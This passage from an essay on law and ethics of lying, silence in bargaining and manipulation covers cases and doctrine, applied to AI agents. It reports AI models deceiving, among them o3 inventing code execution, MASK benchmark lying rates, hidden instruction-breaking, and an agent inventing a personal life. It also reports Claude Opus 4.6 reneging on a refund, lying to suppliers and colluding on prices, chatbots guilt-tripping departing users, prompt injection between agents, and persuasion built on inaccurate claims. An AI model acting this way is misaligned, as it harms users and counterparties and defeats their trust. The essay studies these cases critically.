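Thompson argued that he had borrowed $110,000, and had just not mentioned the rest. The Court held unanimously that the law applies only to false statements, not to misleading ones that are true. Congress had used the word "misleading" in other laws, so leaving it out of this one mattered. But the justices sent the case back to the lower courts to consider whether Thompson's statement was actually false in context, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the jury had already settled that it was. A person or AI agent that relies on the literal truth of its words is therefore taking a legal risk, since a jury may understand those words differently.

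### Lies that the US Constitution protects

Legislators in the United States could not close all these gaps. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, announced at a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. He had never served in the military. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal, whether or not the speaker gained anything from the lie.

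In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck that law down by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that a statement loses First Amendment protection simply because it is false. Laws against fraud and perjury are different, he wrote, because they address a further harm, such as a loss of property or damage to the courts. He also thought that other people could correct a lie like Alvarez's, for example by publishing a list of the medal's real recipients. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, would have given such lies less protection but thought a narrower law could serve the same purpose. He noted that false statements can spare people embarrassment or comfort the sick. The three dissenters thought that lies about medals did real harm and had no value worth protecting.

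In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law, which applies only if the liar intends to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit. Alvarez therefore has an immunity as well as a liberty to boast, like the columnist with her cruel opinion of a senator. His immunity protects him only against laws that punish a lie merely for being a lie.

### Why a lie can be wrong when nobody loses anything

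Many philosophers think the babysitter wronged the parents by lying, even though the lie did not harm them. Gorsuch called the lie "victimless", which would be right if people could be wronged only by being harmed.

Immanuel Kant gave one reason why lying is wrong in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), using the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. The lender can't agree to the borrower's plan, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it. Kant concluded that the borrower was using the lender merely as a means. The same argument applies to the babysitter, since the parents never had a chance to decide whether to trust someone with a burglary conviction. But in a 1797 essay, Kant argued that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, which most people find hard to accept.

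Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher, offered a different explanation in *Speech Matters* (2014). People cannot see into each other's minds, so they depend on sincere speech to find out what others think. A liar abuses this means of communication by presenting his words as a reliable guide to what he believes when they are not. On this view, a lie is wrong even if the listener sees through it. Shiffrin thought that deceiving people with true words could also be wrong, but for other reasons. She also allowed lying to the murderer, who has no right to expect honest help with a killing. Unlike the justices who sided with Alvarez, she argued that free speech principles give deliberate lies little protection.

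White lies are a good test of these views. An aunt knits her nephew an ugly jumper for his birthday and he says he loves it. An account based only on harm permits this, while Kant's strict rule seems to forbid it. Shiffrin's account is more helpful because it distinguishes between situations. If both understand that people always praise presents, the aunt has little reason to treat his words as evidence of what he thinks, and he has not abused her trust. If she then says she is about to spend a month knitting him another and wants his honest opinion, the same words become a lie that wrongs her. But people often disagree about which situation they are in. The nephew may think he is being polite while his aunt thinks he is telling her the truth.

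### What a law-bound assistant could say

This disagreement is likely to be common when people ask AI systems about their own work. Suppose a user has spent four years on a novel and asks an assistant whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The assistant has found serious problems with the plot but tells her the book is wonderful. She wanted an assessment, so this is more than politeness. But praise is opinion, and a court may not count a year of rejections as a financial loss.

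An assistant could also lie about itself. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no laptop and could not run code in that setting. If a user relies on such a claim and loses money, fraud or consumer law may give her a remedy. If she only wastes an evening looking for the error, she probably has no remedy. Lies about other people can also be lawful, as the one about Tom was.

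Some newer laws deal with one lie, an AI system's claim to be human. In the United States, these laws come mainly from the states. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

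These laws still permit some deception. Suppose a man in California has an AI agent write to his mother every Sunday in his name, and she treasures the letters. The 2019 law does not apply because nobody is selling anything or seeking a vote. The companion chatbot law protects people who use such chatbots, and she is not using one.

### Telling lies from mistakes

It can be hard to establish whether an AI system has lied, because a false answer may be an error, and most tests of AI accuracy do not distinguish the two. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues tried to do so in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a set of about 1,500 test cases. In each case, they first asked a model a question in several neutral ways to find out what it consistently treated as true, which they took to be its belief. They then asked about the same matter in a situation that gave the model a reason to lie, such as an instruction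 to protect a company's image. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted that belief, so they treated a consistently mistaken model as inaccurate but not dishonest.

Many of the leading models tested on the benchmark lied in 20% to 60% of cases. Larger models had more factual knowledge but were not more honest. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current assistants lie. Some of the answers may not have been lies, since a model told to act as a company's spokesman might be playing a part. But the benchmark also leaves out misleading statements that are literally true, so a model that answered every question the way Bronston did could score well.

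Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty (Joglekar and colleagues, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*). In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. Such reports could help the user whose assistant deleted the failing tests, but they wouldn't help Priya, because the assistant that wrote to her followed its instructions exactly, and any confession would have gone to her flatmate.

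## Silence and hard bargaining

A seller who says nothing about a fault has not lied, but the buyer may pay for something she would otherwise have refused. The traditional rule for sales in the United States and England is *caveat emptor*, Latin for "let the buyer beware". Sellers have no general duty to volunteer what they know, so buyers have to inspect the goods, ask questions or demand a written promise about their condition. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, connects the rule with nineteenth-century individualism. In one case it cites, a man in Massachusetts found termites in a house he had bought from a savings bank and claimed that the bank had known about them. The state's highest court held in 1942 that he had no remedy even if the bank had known.

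Courts elsewhere have been more favorable to buyers. *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs* (Borden, 2008) describes a later termite case in which the Washington State Supreme Court held that the sellers should have disclosed the infestation because a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it.

### When a party has to speak

US law requires people to disclose facts in several situations, many of which are covered in *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure* (Wonnell, 1991). Someone who chooses to speak must not mislead by leaving out facts. If a seller says a roofer repaired the roof last spring, he must add that the roofer also told him to replace it. He must also correct a statement that stops being true before the sale, for example if he said the cellar was dry and it has since flooded.

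Courts are also harder on active concealment than on silence. A seller who paints over a damp stain, for example, has acted to stop the buyer from discovering the damp. Fiduciaries, such as a lawyer buying land from her own client, generally have to disclose what they know about the deal.

Legislatures have added further duties. Craswell (2006) notes that consumer protection statutes regularly require sellers to disclose information. For instance, federal law requires sellers of most older homes to disclose any lead paint they know about.

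Beyond these rules the law is vague. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, one party's silence counts as a false statement if the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal and the silence breaches good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. Wonnell complains that wording like this can mean anything, but he finds two patterns in the cases. Courts expect more disclosure from sellers than from buyers, and more about the thing for sale than about outside events that affect its price. A West Virginia court required the seller of a house to disclose that it stood on filled ground, which had caused structural problems. A South Carolina court let a buyer of land keep quiet about a valuable lime deposit on it.

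### Organ's tobacco

The most famous US case on a buyer's silence is the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). During the War of 1812, a British blockade of New Orleans kept the price of tobacco low. On the evening of 18 February 1815, the merchant Hector Organ was negotiating with Francis Girault, of the firm Peter Laidlaw & Co., to buy 111 large barrels of tobacco. That night, three men brought news from the British fleet that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. One of the men had a brother with a one-third share in the profits of Organ's purchase, and the brother told Organ the news early the next morning.

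Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. The court record contains no answer, and Laidlaw's lawyer said that Organ kept silent. They agreed on a price of about $7,545. A handbill announced the peace at eight o'clock, and the value of the tobacco rose by 30% to 50%, which would have given Organ a gain of roughly $2,300 to $3,800. The firm then took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

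Organ's lawyer, Francis Scott Key, conceded that his client might have acted wrongly in conscience, but argued that "the sphere of morality is more extensive than the limits of civil jurisdiction", and that caveat emptor could never have become law if law and morality had the same limits. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that Organ had no duty to reveal the news, because such a duty would be hard to limit when both sides had equal access to the information. But he added that neither side may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other". The trial judge had told the jury to find for Organ, so the Supreme Court ordered a new trial to let a jury decide whether Organ had imposed on Girault.

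The moral question goes back at least to Cicero. The report of the case includes the French jurist Robert Pothier's discussion of Cicero's example, in which a merchant brings grain to Rhodes during a shortage, knowing that many more grain ships are close behind. Pothier imagined the merchant selling for 100 livres what would be worth 20 in two days. He found this hard to excuse in conscience, but was sure that no court would hear the buyers' complaint.

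### Should the law reward people for finding things out?

Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, gave an economic defence of silence. Borden illustrates it with the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur, which surveyed land in Ontario from the air and found signs of minerals under a farm. For $500 it bought an option to acquire the mining rights for $18,000. The deposits turned out to be worth around a billion dollars. (The sellers had kept a right to 10% of the profits, but they sued anyway.) Kronman's argument runs as follows:

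1. Surveys cost money, and society benefits when someone finds the minerals.
2. If the company had to tell the owner what it had found, he would raise his price or refuse to sell, and so take the benefit of its work.
3. Companies that expected this would stop paying for surveys, and the minerals would stay in the ground.

The law should therefore let buyers keep quiet about what they learned through deliberate search. The argument gives less protection to information that people find by luck, since they would have found it anyway. It also supports making sellers disclose termites, because homeowners learn about their houses by living in them, and a duty to disclose is unlikely to discourage that.

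The main objection is that private information can be profitable without being useful to anyone else. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished *discovery*, which reveals something that might otherwise have stayed hidden, from *foreknowledge* of something that everyone will soon learn. Kronman argued that Organ's purchase was useful because the market, and eventually farmers, learned from its price that tobacco was worth more. In 1988, Robert Birmingham replied that all of New Orleans was about to hear of the peace anyway. No farmer planted anything differently because Organ heard first, so his gain was simply Girault's loss. Borden finds this persuasive, and it seems right. Kronman's argument is a much better defense of the mining company than of Organ.

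The argument for rewarding a buyer's research may also justify lying. Saul Levmore pointed out in 1982 that a careful landowner will ask every buyer whether they know of any minerals, and a buyer who refuses to answer reveals that they do. If the aim is to protect the buyer's investment, Levmore concluded, the law should let the buyer lie. Borden objects that people would trust each other less under such a rule, and proposes instead that a buyer should have to give a truthful hint that there is something to find. Courts do not follow Levmore's rule, so they must care about more than rewarding research, but no theory has explained exactly what. Kimberly Krawiec and Kathryn Zeiler examined 466 cases on silence, and Borden reports that none of the theories they tested fitted the decisions.

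AI agents could weaken Kronman's argument further by making searches cheap. In 1990, a twelve-year-old boy in Illinois paid a shop $12 for a baseball card that he knew was worth $1,200. The shop sued, and the case settled. An agent could look for such mistakes in thousands of online shops every night. A very small reward for each mistake it found would be enough to justify the search, though somebody would still have to pay to build the agent.

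### Good faith before the contract

German law requires more of negotiators. In 1861, the jurist Rudolf von Jhering argued that a person whose blameworthy conduct during negotiations prevents a valid contract should compensate the other side. German courts developed this idea, called *culpa in contrahendo* (fault in contracting), and the Civil Code has included it since 2002. The code requires people who start negotiating to consider each other's rights and interests. Someone who leads the other side to think a contract is certain and then withdraws for no good reason may have to pay the other side's wasted costs. Negotiators may still bargain hard, and they do not have to reveal everything. But someone selling a used car must disclose serious accident damage he knows about, even if the buyer does not ask.

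English law rejects any general duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business had provisionally agreed to sell it for £2 million. They promised to stop talking to other buyers if the purchasers provided a letter from their bank confirming that they had the money. The purchasers produced the letter, but the owners sold to someone else. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, refused to enforce the promise. Lord Ackner called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". He also thought it unworkable, because either side may withdraw at any time and a court could not tell whether its reasons were proper. The purchasers kept only £700 in damages for misrepresentation, since English law does penalise false statements in negotiations.

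Most US states are closer to England on this point. The general duty of good faith in US contract law begins once there is a contract, so it does not help someone who is still negotiating.

### The bluffs that lawyers may make

US law tolerates some false statements in bargaining. Most states have adopted some form of the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers. As PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains, Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But under an official comment, estimates of price or value, and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept, are ordinarily not statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would accept $50,000 can therefore usually say that the client won't take less than $80,000. Lawyers also generally have no duty to inform an opposing person of relevant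 facts, according to the version in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*.

In an opinion quoted in ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*, the ABA's ethics committee explained that such posturing is tolerated because nobody in a negotiation would ordinarily be expected to rely on it. The tolerance does not cover misstating facts that someone could check. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* gives misstating a cost figure as an example. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, state bars have punished lawyers for lying about the limits of an insurance policy, and for settling a case without disclosing that the client had died.

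These rules apply only to lawyers, but fraud law reaches similar results by requiring that a false statement be material and that the victim reasonably rely on it. In 2016, a federal appeals court reversed the wire fraud convictions of a bank executive, David Weimert, who had misled both sides of a sale about what the other side wanted. The court held that lies about negotiating positions were not material.

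Bluffing also has a moral defence. If both sides know that people exaggerate their limits, neither has much reason to treat "that's my final offer" as sincere. Two lawyers settling a claim probably know this, but a student renting her first flat may not. An AI agent that negotiates with thousands of people is bound to meet many like her. If a court decides that she should have known the other side might be bluffing, the law protects her no better than it protects the lawyers.

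### One car sale, four tactics

Suppose a private seller will accept any price above $8,000 for his car, and a buyer would pay up to $10,000 for it in good condition. If the car is in good condition, the sale creates $2,000 of value for them to divide. If they split it evenly, the price is $9,000 and each gains $1,000.

Now suppose the seller falsely says he can't go below $9,600, and the buyer agrees to pay that. He gains $1,600 and she gains $400. The lie has moved $600 from her to him, but she is still better off than if she had not bought the car. He would get the same result by inventing a rival buyer who has offered $9,600. With either lie, if he had named a figure above $10,000, she might have walked away, and neither of them would have gained anything.

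If the car has a hidden fault that costs $1,500 to repair, it is worth only $8,500 to the buyer, and the sale creates $500 of value. If the seller tells her about the fault, they might settle on $8,250 and gain $250 each. If he conceals it and she pays $9,000, he gains $1,000 and she loses $500. The table assumes a private sale in a typical US state.

| What the seller does | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Legal status |
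|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound car, honest haggling | $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Lawful |
| Sound car, false minimum | $9,600 | $1,600 | $400 | Usually lawful |
| Sound car, invented rival offer | $9,600 | $1,600 | $400 | Risky, and fraud in some states |
| Faulty car, fault disclosed | $8,250 | $250 | $250 | Lawful |
| Faulty car, silence | $9,000 | $1,000 | −$500 | Often lawful, depending on the state and the fault |
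| Faulty car, false answer to a direct question | $9,000 | $1,000 | −$500 | Fraud if she reasonably relies on it |

The seller's false minimum price and invented offer cost the buyer the same amount, but the invented offer is a false claim about whether something happened. In 1952, Massachusetts's highest court let a tenant sue his landlord for inventing a rival willing to pay more than double the rent.

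Silence about the fault costs the buyer exactly as much as the false answer, and the legal difference between them depends on whether she thought to ask. Silence also costs her far more than the false minimum, even though only the false minimum is a lie. So the legal ranking of these tactics does not match the harm they do. Concealment can even cause a sale that should not happen. If the repair cost $2,500, the car would be worth $7,500 to her and $8,000 to the seller, and a sale at any price would leave them $500 worse off overall.

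A law-bound agent selling the car would therefore answer the buyer's direct question truthfully, but might try to keep her from asking it. For example, it could fill the conversation with true, pleasant details about the new tyres, as long as these did not amount to a half-truth about the car's condition.

### What negotiating agents have done

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in a marketplace on Slack. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting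 Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees actually exchanged goods according to one of the Opus-only versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each than people with a weaker Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller had an Opus agent and $38 when the seller had a Haiku agent.

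The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents behave when companies compete for large sums. But it is legal to outbargain a weaker agent, and people who don't know they got a worse deal will not complain about it.

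Telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales. Instructions mattered more in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), for which Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition where people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then took part in more than 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used *prompt injection*, slipping instructions into a message to make the other side's agent act against its own principal.

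Anthropic did not report any serious fraud in its marketplace, but one agent made up a personal life. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a human online. The story was harmless, but the same habit could do harm if a landlord's agent told applicants about other people who had viewed the flat and those people did not exist.

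In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported worse behaviour. In its simulation, a model manages a vending machine business for a year and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than any earlier model. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it falsely told suppliers that it bought exclusively from them. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to charge the same prices. Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so the model might have acted differently with real customers.

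A law-bound agent should refuse most of this. The claim about exclusive buying is a specific false statement made to get a better price, which in a real business would probably be fraud. Agreeing on prices with competitors is a crime under US federal antitrust law, even if nobody lies. But that law requires an agreement. If two petrol stations' agents each watch the other's prices, and each works out for itself that cutting its own would only start a price war, both can keep prices high without breaking that law. Drivers would then pay about as much as if the stations had conspired.

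## Manipulation short of fraud

Each tactic in the car sale controlled what the buyer knew. A seller can also influence how she decides. Suppose he answers every question about the car honestly, then mentions that his children have been counting the days until the holiday this money will pay for. She has all the information she needs, but she may pay $500 more than she meant to because haggling now feels mean. This is manipulation, roughly defined as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to decide for themselves. US law has no general rule against it, and the sale would stand.

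### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Four everyday cases help to compare the main candidates:

- A woman plans to spend Christmas with friends. Her mother says that's fine, she will just eat alone.
- A shop assistant tells every customer that hardly anyone has the shoulders for this coat.
- A hotel website says one room is left at this price, when there are thirty.
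- A doctor shows a smoker a real photograph of a cancerous lung.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions.

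The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

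The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence can be called manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect that capacity.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Reflective choice (Sunstein) |
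|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt trip | No, the daughter can see it | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes |
| Flattery | Only if the customer misses the motive | Yes, if he believes it | Probably |
| False urgency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True, frightening photograph | No | No, if the fear fits the danger | Arguably |

The guilt trip is the biggest problem for the hidden-influence account, because the daughter knows exactly what her mother is doing and may cancel her plans anyway. Sunstein jokingly tried an equally obvious guilt trip in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He told the interviewer that he would be too sad to cope if people disliked his book, and mentioned his two children and two dogs.

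On Noggle's account, a guilt trip is manipulative only if the guilt is undeserved. If a daughter had promised to come home for Christmas, her mother may fairly remind her. The same test applies to frightening photographs. A photograph of the harm smoking does is not manipulative, because fear is a reasonable response to smoking. A railway company that showed nervous travellers pictures of a plane crash would be manipulating them, because it would make them more afraid of flying than they should be. Sunstein's account has more trouble separating these cases, because both photographs work on emotion more than reflection, and the answer depends on how much reflection counts as "sufficiently" engaged.

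Noggle's account seems to give the best answers in these four cases, though somebody has to decide how much guilt or fear is appropriate. It has more difficulty with nagging. A man who buys a subscription the tenth time an app prompts him may have no false belief or misplaced emotion, only less resistance after being worn down. Noggle replied in 2025 that this kind of pressure makes people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is an open question whether that reply will convince people.

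### Undue influence

The closest thing in US law to a rule against manipulation is *undue influence*, a state-law doctrine that lets a person cancel a contract or other transaction someone pressured them into. A California appeals court set out the best-known test in a case about Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher whom police arrested in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity.

According to Odorizzi, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him and that there was no time to see a lawyer. They would keep his arrest quiet if he resigned at once; otherwise they would dismiss him and publicise it. He resigned. A month later the criminal charges were dismissed, but the district refused to take him back.

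The court found no duress, because the district had a legal right to start dismissal proceedings, and no adequate claim of fraud. But as Fleming explained in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), undue influence requires neither an illegal threat nor a false statement. It is persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". A court looks for it in two steps:

1. It asks whether the person was unusually susceptible. Old age, illness, exhaustion or grief can be enough, even if the condition was brief.
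2. It asks whether the other side applied excessive pressure.

Fleming listed seven signs of excessive pressure, and said that several usually appear together:

- The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
- The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
- The stronger side insists on finishing at once.
- It puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
- Several people work on one.
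- The weaker side has no adviser present.
- The stronger side says there is no time to consult one.

Odorizzi's account included almost all of them, so the court let his claim proceed without deciding whether the account was true. In an earlier Michigan case that Fleming described, a broker and four companions arrived at a landowner's house at one in the morning and told her the deal would collapse unless she signed immediately.

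Ordinary selling rarely comes close to undue influence. Fleming's example was a woman who buys a dress on impulse after the saleswoman has "used all her wiles", and later learns from a friend that it isn't very fashionable. She is still bound by the purchase. A shopping app with a countdown timer shows at most two of the seven signs. The customer opened it herself, at home, and can call a friend or close the app. An AI companion would be much closer to undue influence if it talked a grieving user into an expensive purchase at 3 a.m. and told her not to bother her sister about it.

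Even in a clear case of undue influence, the law may do little for the victim. The usual remedy is to undo the transaction, which helps only if there was one. A daughter manipulated into giving up her Christmas plans, for example, has made no transaction that a court could undo.

### Dark patterns

*Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer people into choices they don't want to make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how well they work by offering nearly 2,000 American adults an identity theft protection plan of doubtful value. In the group that could simply accept or decline, about 11% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an acceptance button marked "recommended" and a refusal that made them say they did not want to protect their data, and about 26% accepted. A third group also had to sit through timed screens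 of information before they could refuse, and about 42% accepted.

The aggressive version made many people angry, but the mild version did not, which suggests that mild dark patterns serve companies better. The mild version also worked better on people with less education. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were especially effective. Messages telling people to act now did not increase sign-ups, so the hotel's false urgency may be less effective than its popularity suggests.

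No US federal statute bans dark patterns as such. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, challenges them using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. This 2010 law covers online subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel.

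The FTC used both laws against Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and then made cancelling difficult. According to the agency's 2023 complaint, a customer who wanted to cancel faced four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon settled in September 2025 for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would go to an estimated 35 million people. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, which Amazon may no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping." But Amazon said it only had to keep the sign-up and cancellation process it already used, Ho reported in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*.

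The settlement binds Amazon and sets no precedent for other companies. The case also depended on customers having been charged. A free newsletter that makes readers click "I prefer to stay ignorant" to unsubscribe uses the same trick as the Prime button, but it charges nobody, and the FTC's unfairness power requires substantial injury.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is worded more broadly. It forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the Act defines "online platforms" as services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so Article 25 probably does not cover a private chat with an AI assistant. It also does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

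The EU may adopt a stricter law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, proposes replacing the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would ban dark patterns generally and list ten that are unfair in all circumstances. According to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, a Romanian news report on a leaked draft, the ten included three that would cover the hotel, the newsletter and the nagging app: false claims about stock, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and pressing people repeatedly to change a choice they have already made.

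The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. If they do, the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The proposal applies only to businesses dealing with consumers, so it would not cover the mother at Christmas or Priya's flatmate.

### The manipulation bans in the EU AI Act

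The AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
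3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, *significant harm* to them or to someone else.

Because the second element covers effects as well as aims, a company can break the rule without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour.

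Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations. A well-paid accountant whose wife died last month is vulnerable, but probably not in any of these ways. The Digital Fairness Act would do more to protect him. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it recognises vulnerability arising from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age.

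The significant-harm requirement excludes most everyday manipulation. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and small harms can add up to a significant one over time. An AI system that talked a depressed user out of seeing a doctor could well meet the requirement, but flattering a customer into buying a $60 coat would not, nor would making a user feel guilty enough to stay up an extra half hour.

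Priya's case arguably meets the first four elements, because the message was deceptive, it was meant to change her behaviour, and she dropped a friend she would otherwise have kept. But to meet the threshold, the loss of one friend would also have to count as significant harm, and a regulator seems unlikely to accept that. The flatmate would have a further defence, because the Act's duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

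### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied a kind of manipulation that is usually less harmful than this. They examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbye messages. In roughly four out of ten cases, the chatbot used an emotional appeal to try to keep the user from leaving. It might complain that the user was leaving already, mention a selfie it had just taken, say that it needed the user, or describe itself grabbing the user's arm. One of the six apps never did this, so the behavior is a design choice.

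They then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults and found that these appeals increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple looks large because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Participants kept talking out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. They also recognised the appeals as manipulative and said the appeals made them more likely to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the crudest appeals, but less reason to avoid milder ones such as the selfie.

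Some of these appeals would not count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, because many people noticed what the chatbot was doing. The appeals to guilt would count under Noggle's account, because a program that does nothing until the next message does not miss the user in the meantime.

In most US states, an appeal of this kind to an adult is probably lawful. The user has lost a few minutes but no money, and has made no contract that a court could undo. EU consumer law may offer more protection. Sibony and colleagues point out that the Digital Fairness Act would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision, which a business must not distort by unfair means. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) adds that the proposal's rules on addictive design would let adults switch off features that simulate relationships, and that businesses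 could not offer such features to minors. The proposal exempts businesses that a separate law on children's online safety would cover.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of what a manipulative AI system could achieve, though not all persuasion is manipulation. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans hold short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the debaters, human and AI, received basic facts about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation. In debates where GPT-4 had these facts and one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 was that side 64% of the time.

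Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Talking to a model changed people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a short message the model had written. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point, which suggests that Salvi's result may not generalise.

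The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. This invites people to think, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, which moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, around 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate. A voter who hears twenty claims in ten minutes cannot check them all, and on Noggle's account, knowingly giving him false ones is manipulation. Like Alvarez's boast about his medal, such falsehoods are not fraud, and the First Amendment would make a general US ban on them very difficult to defend.

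### Is manipulation too vague to forbid?

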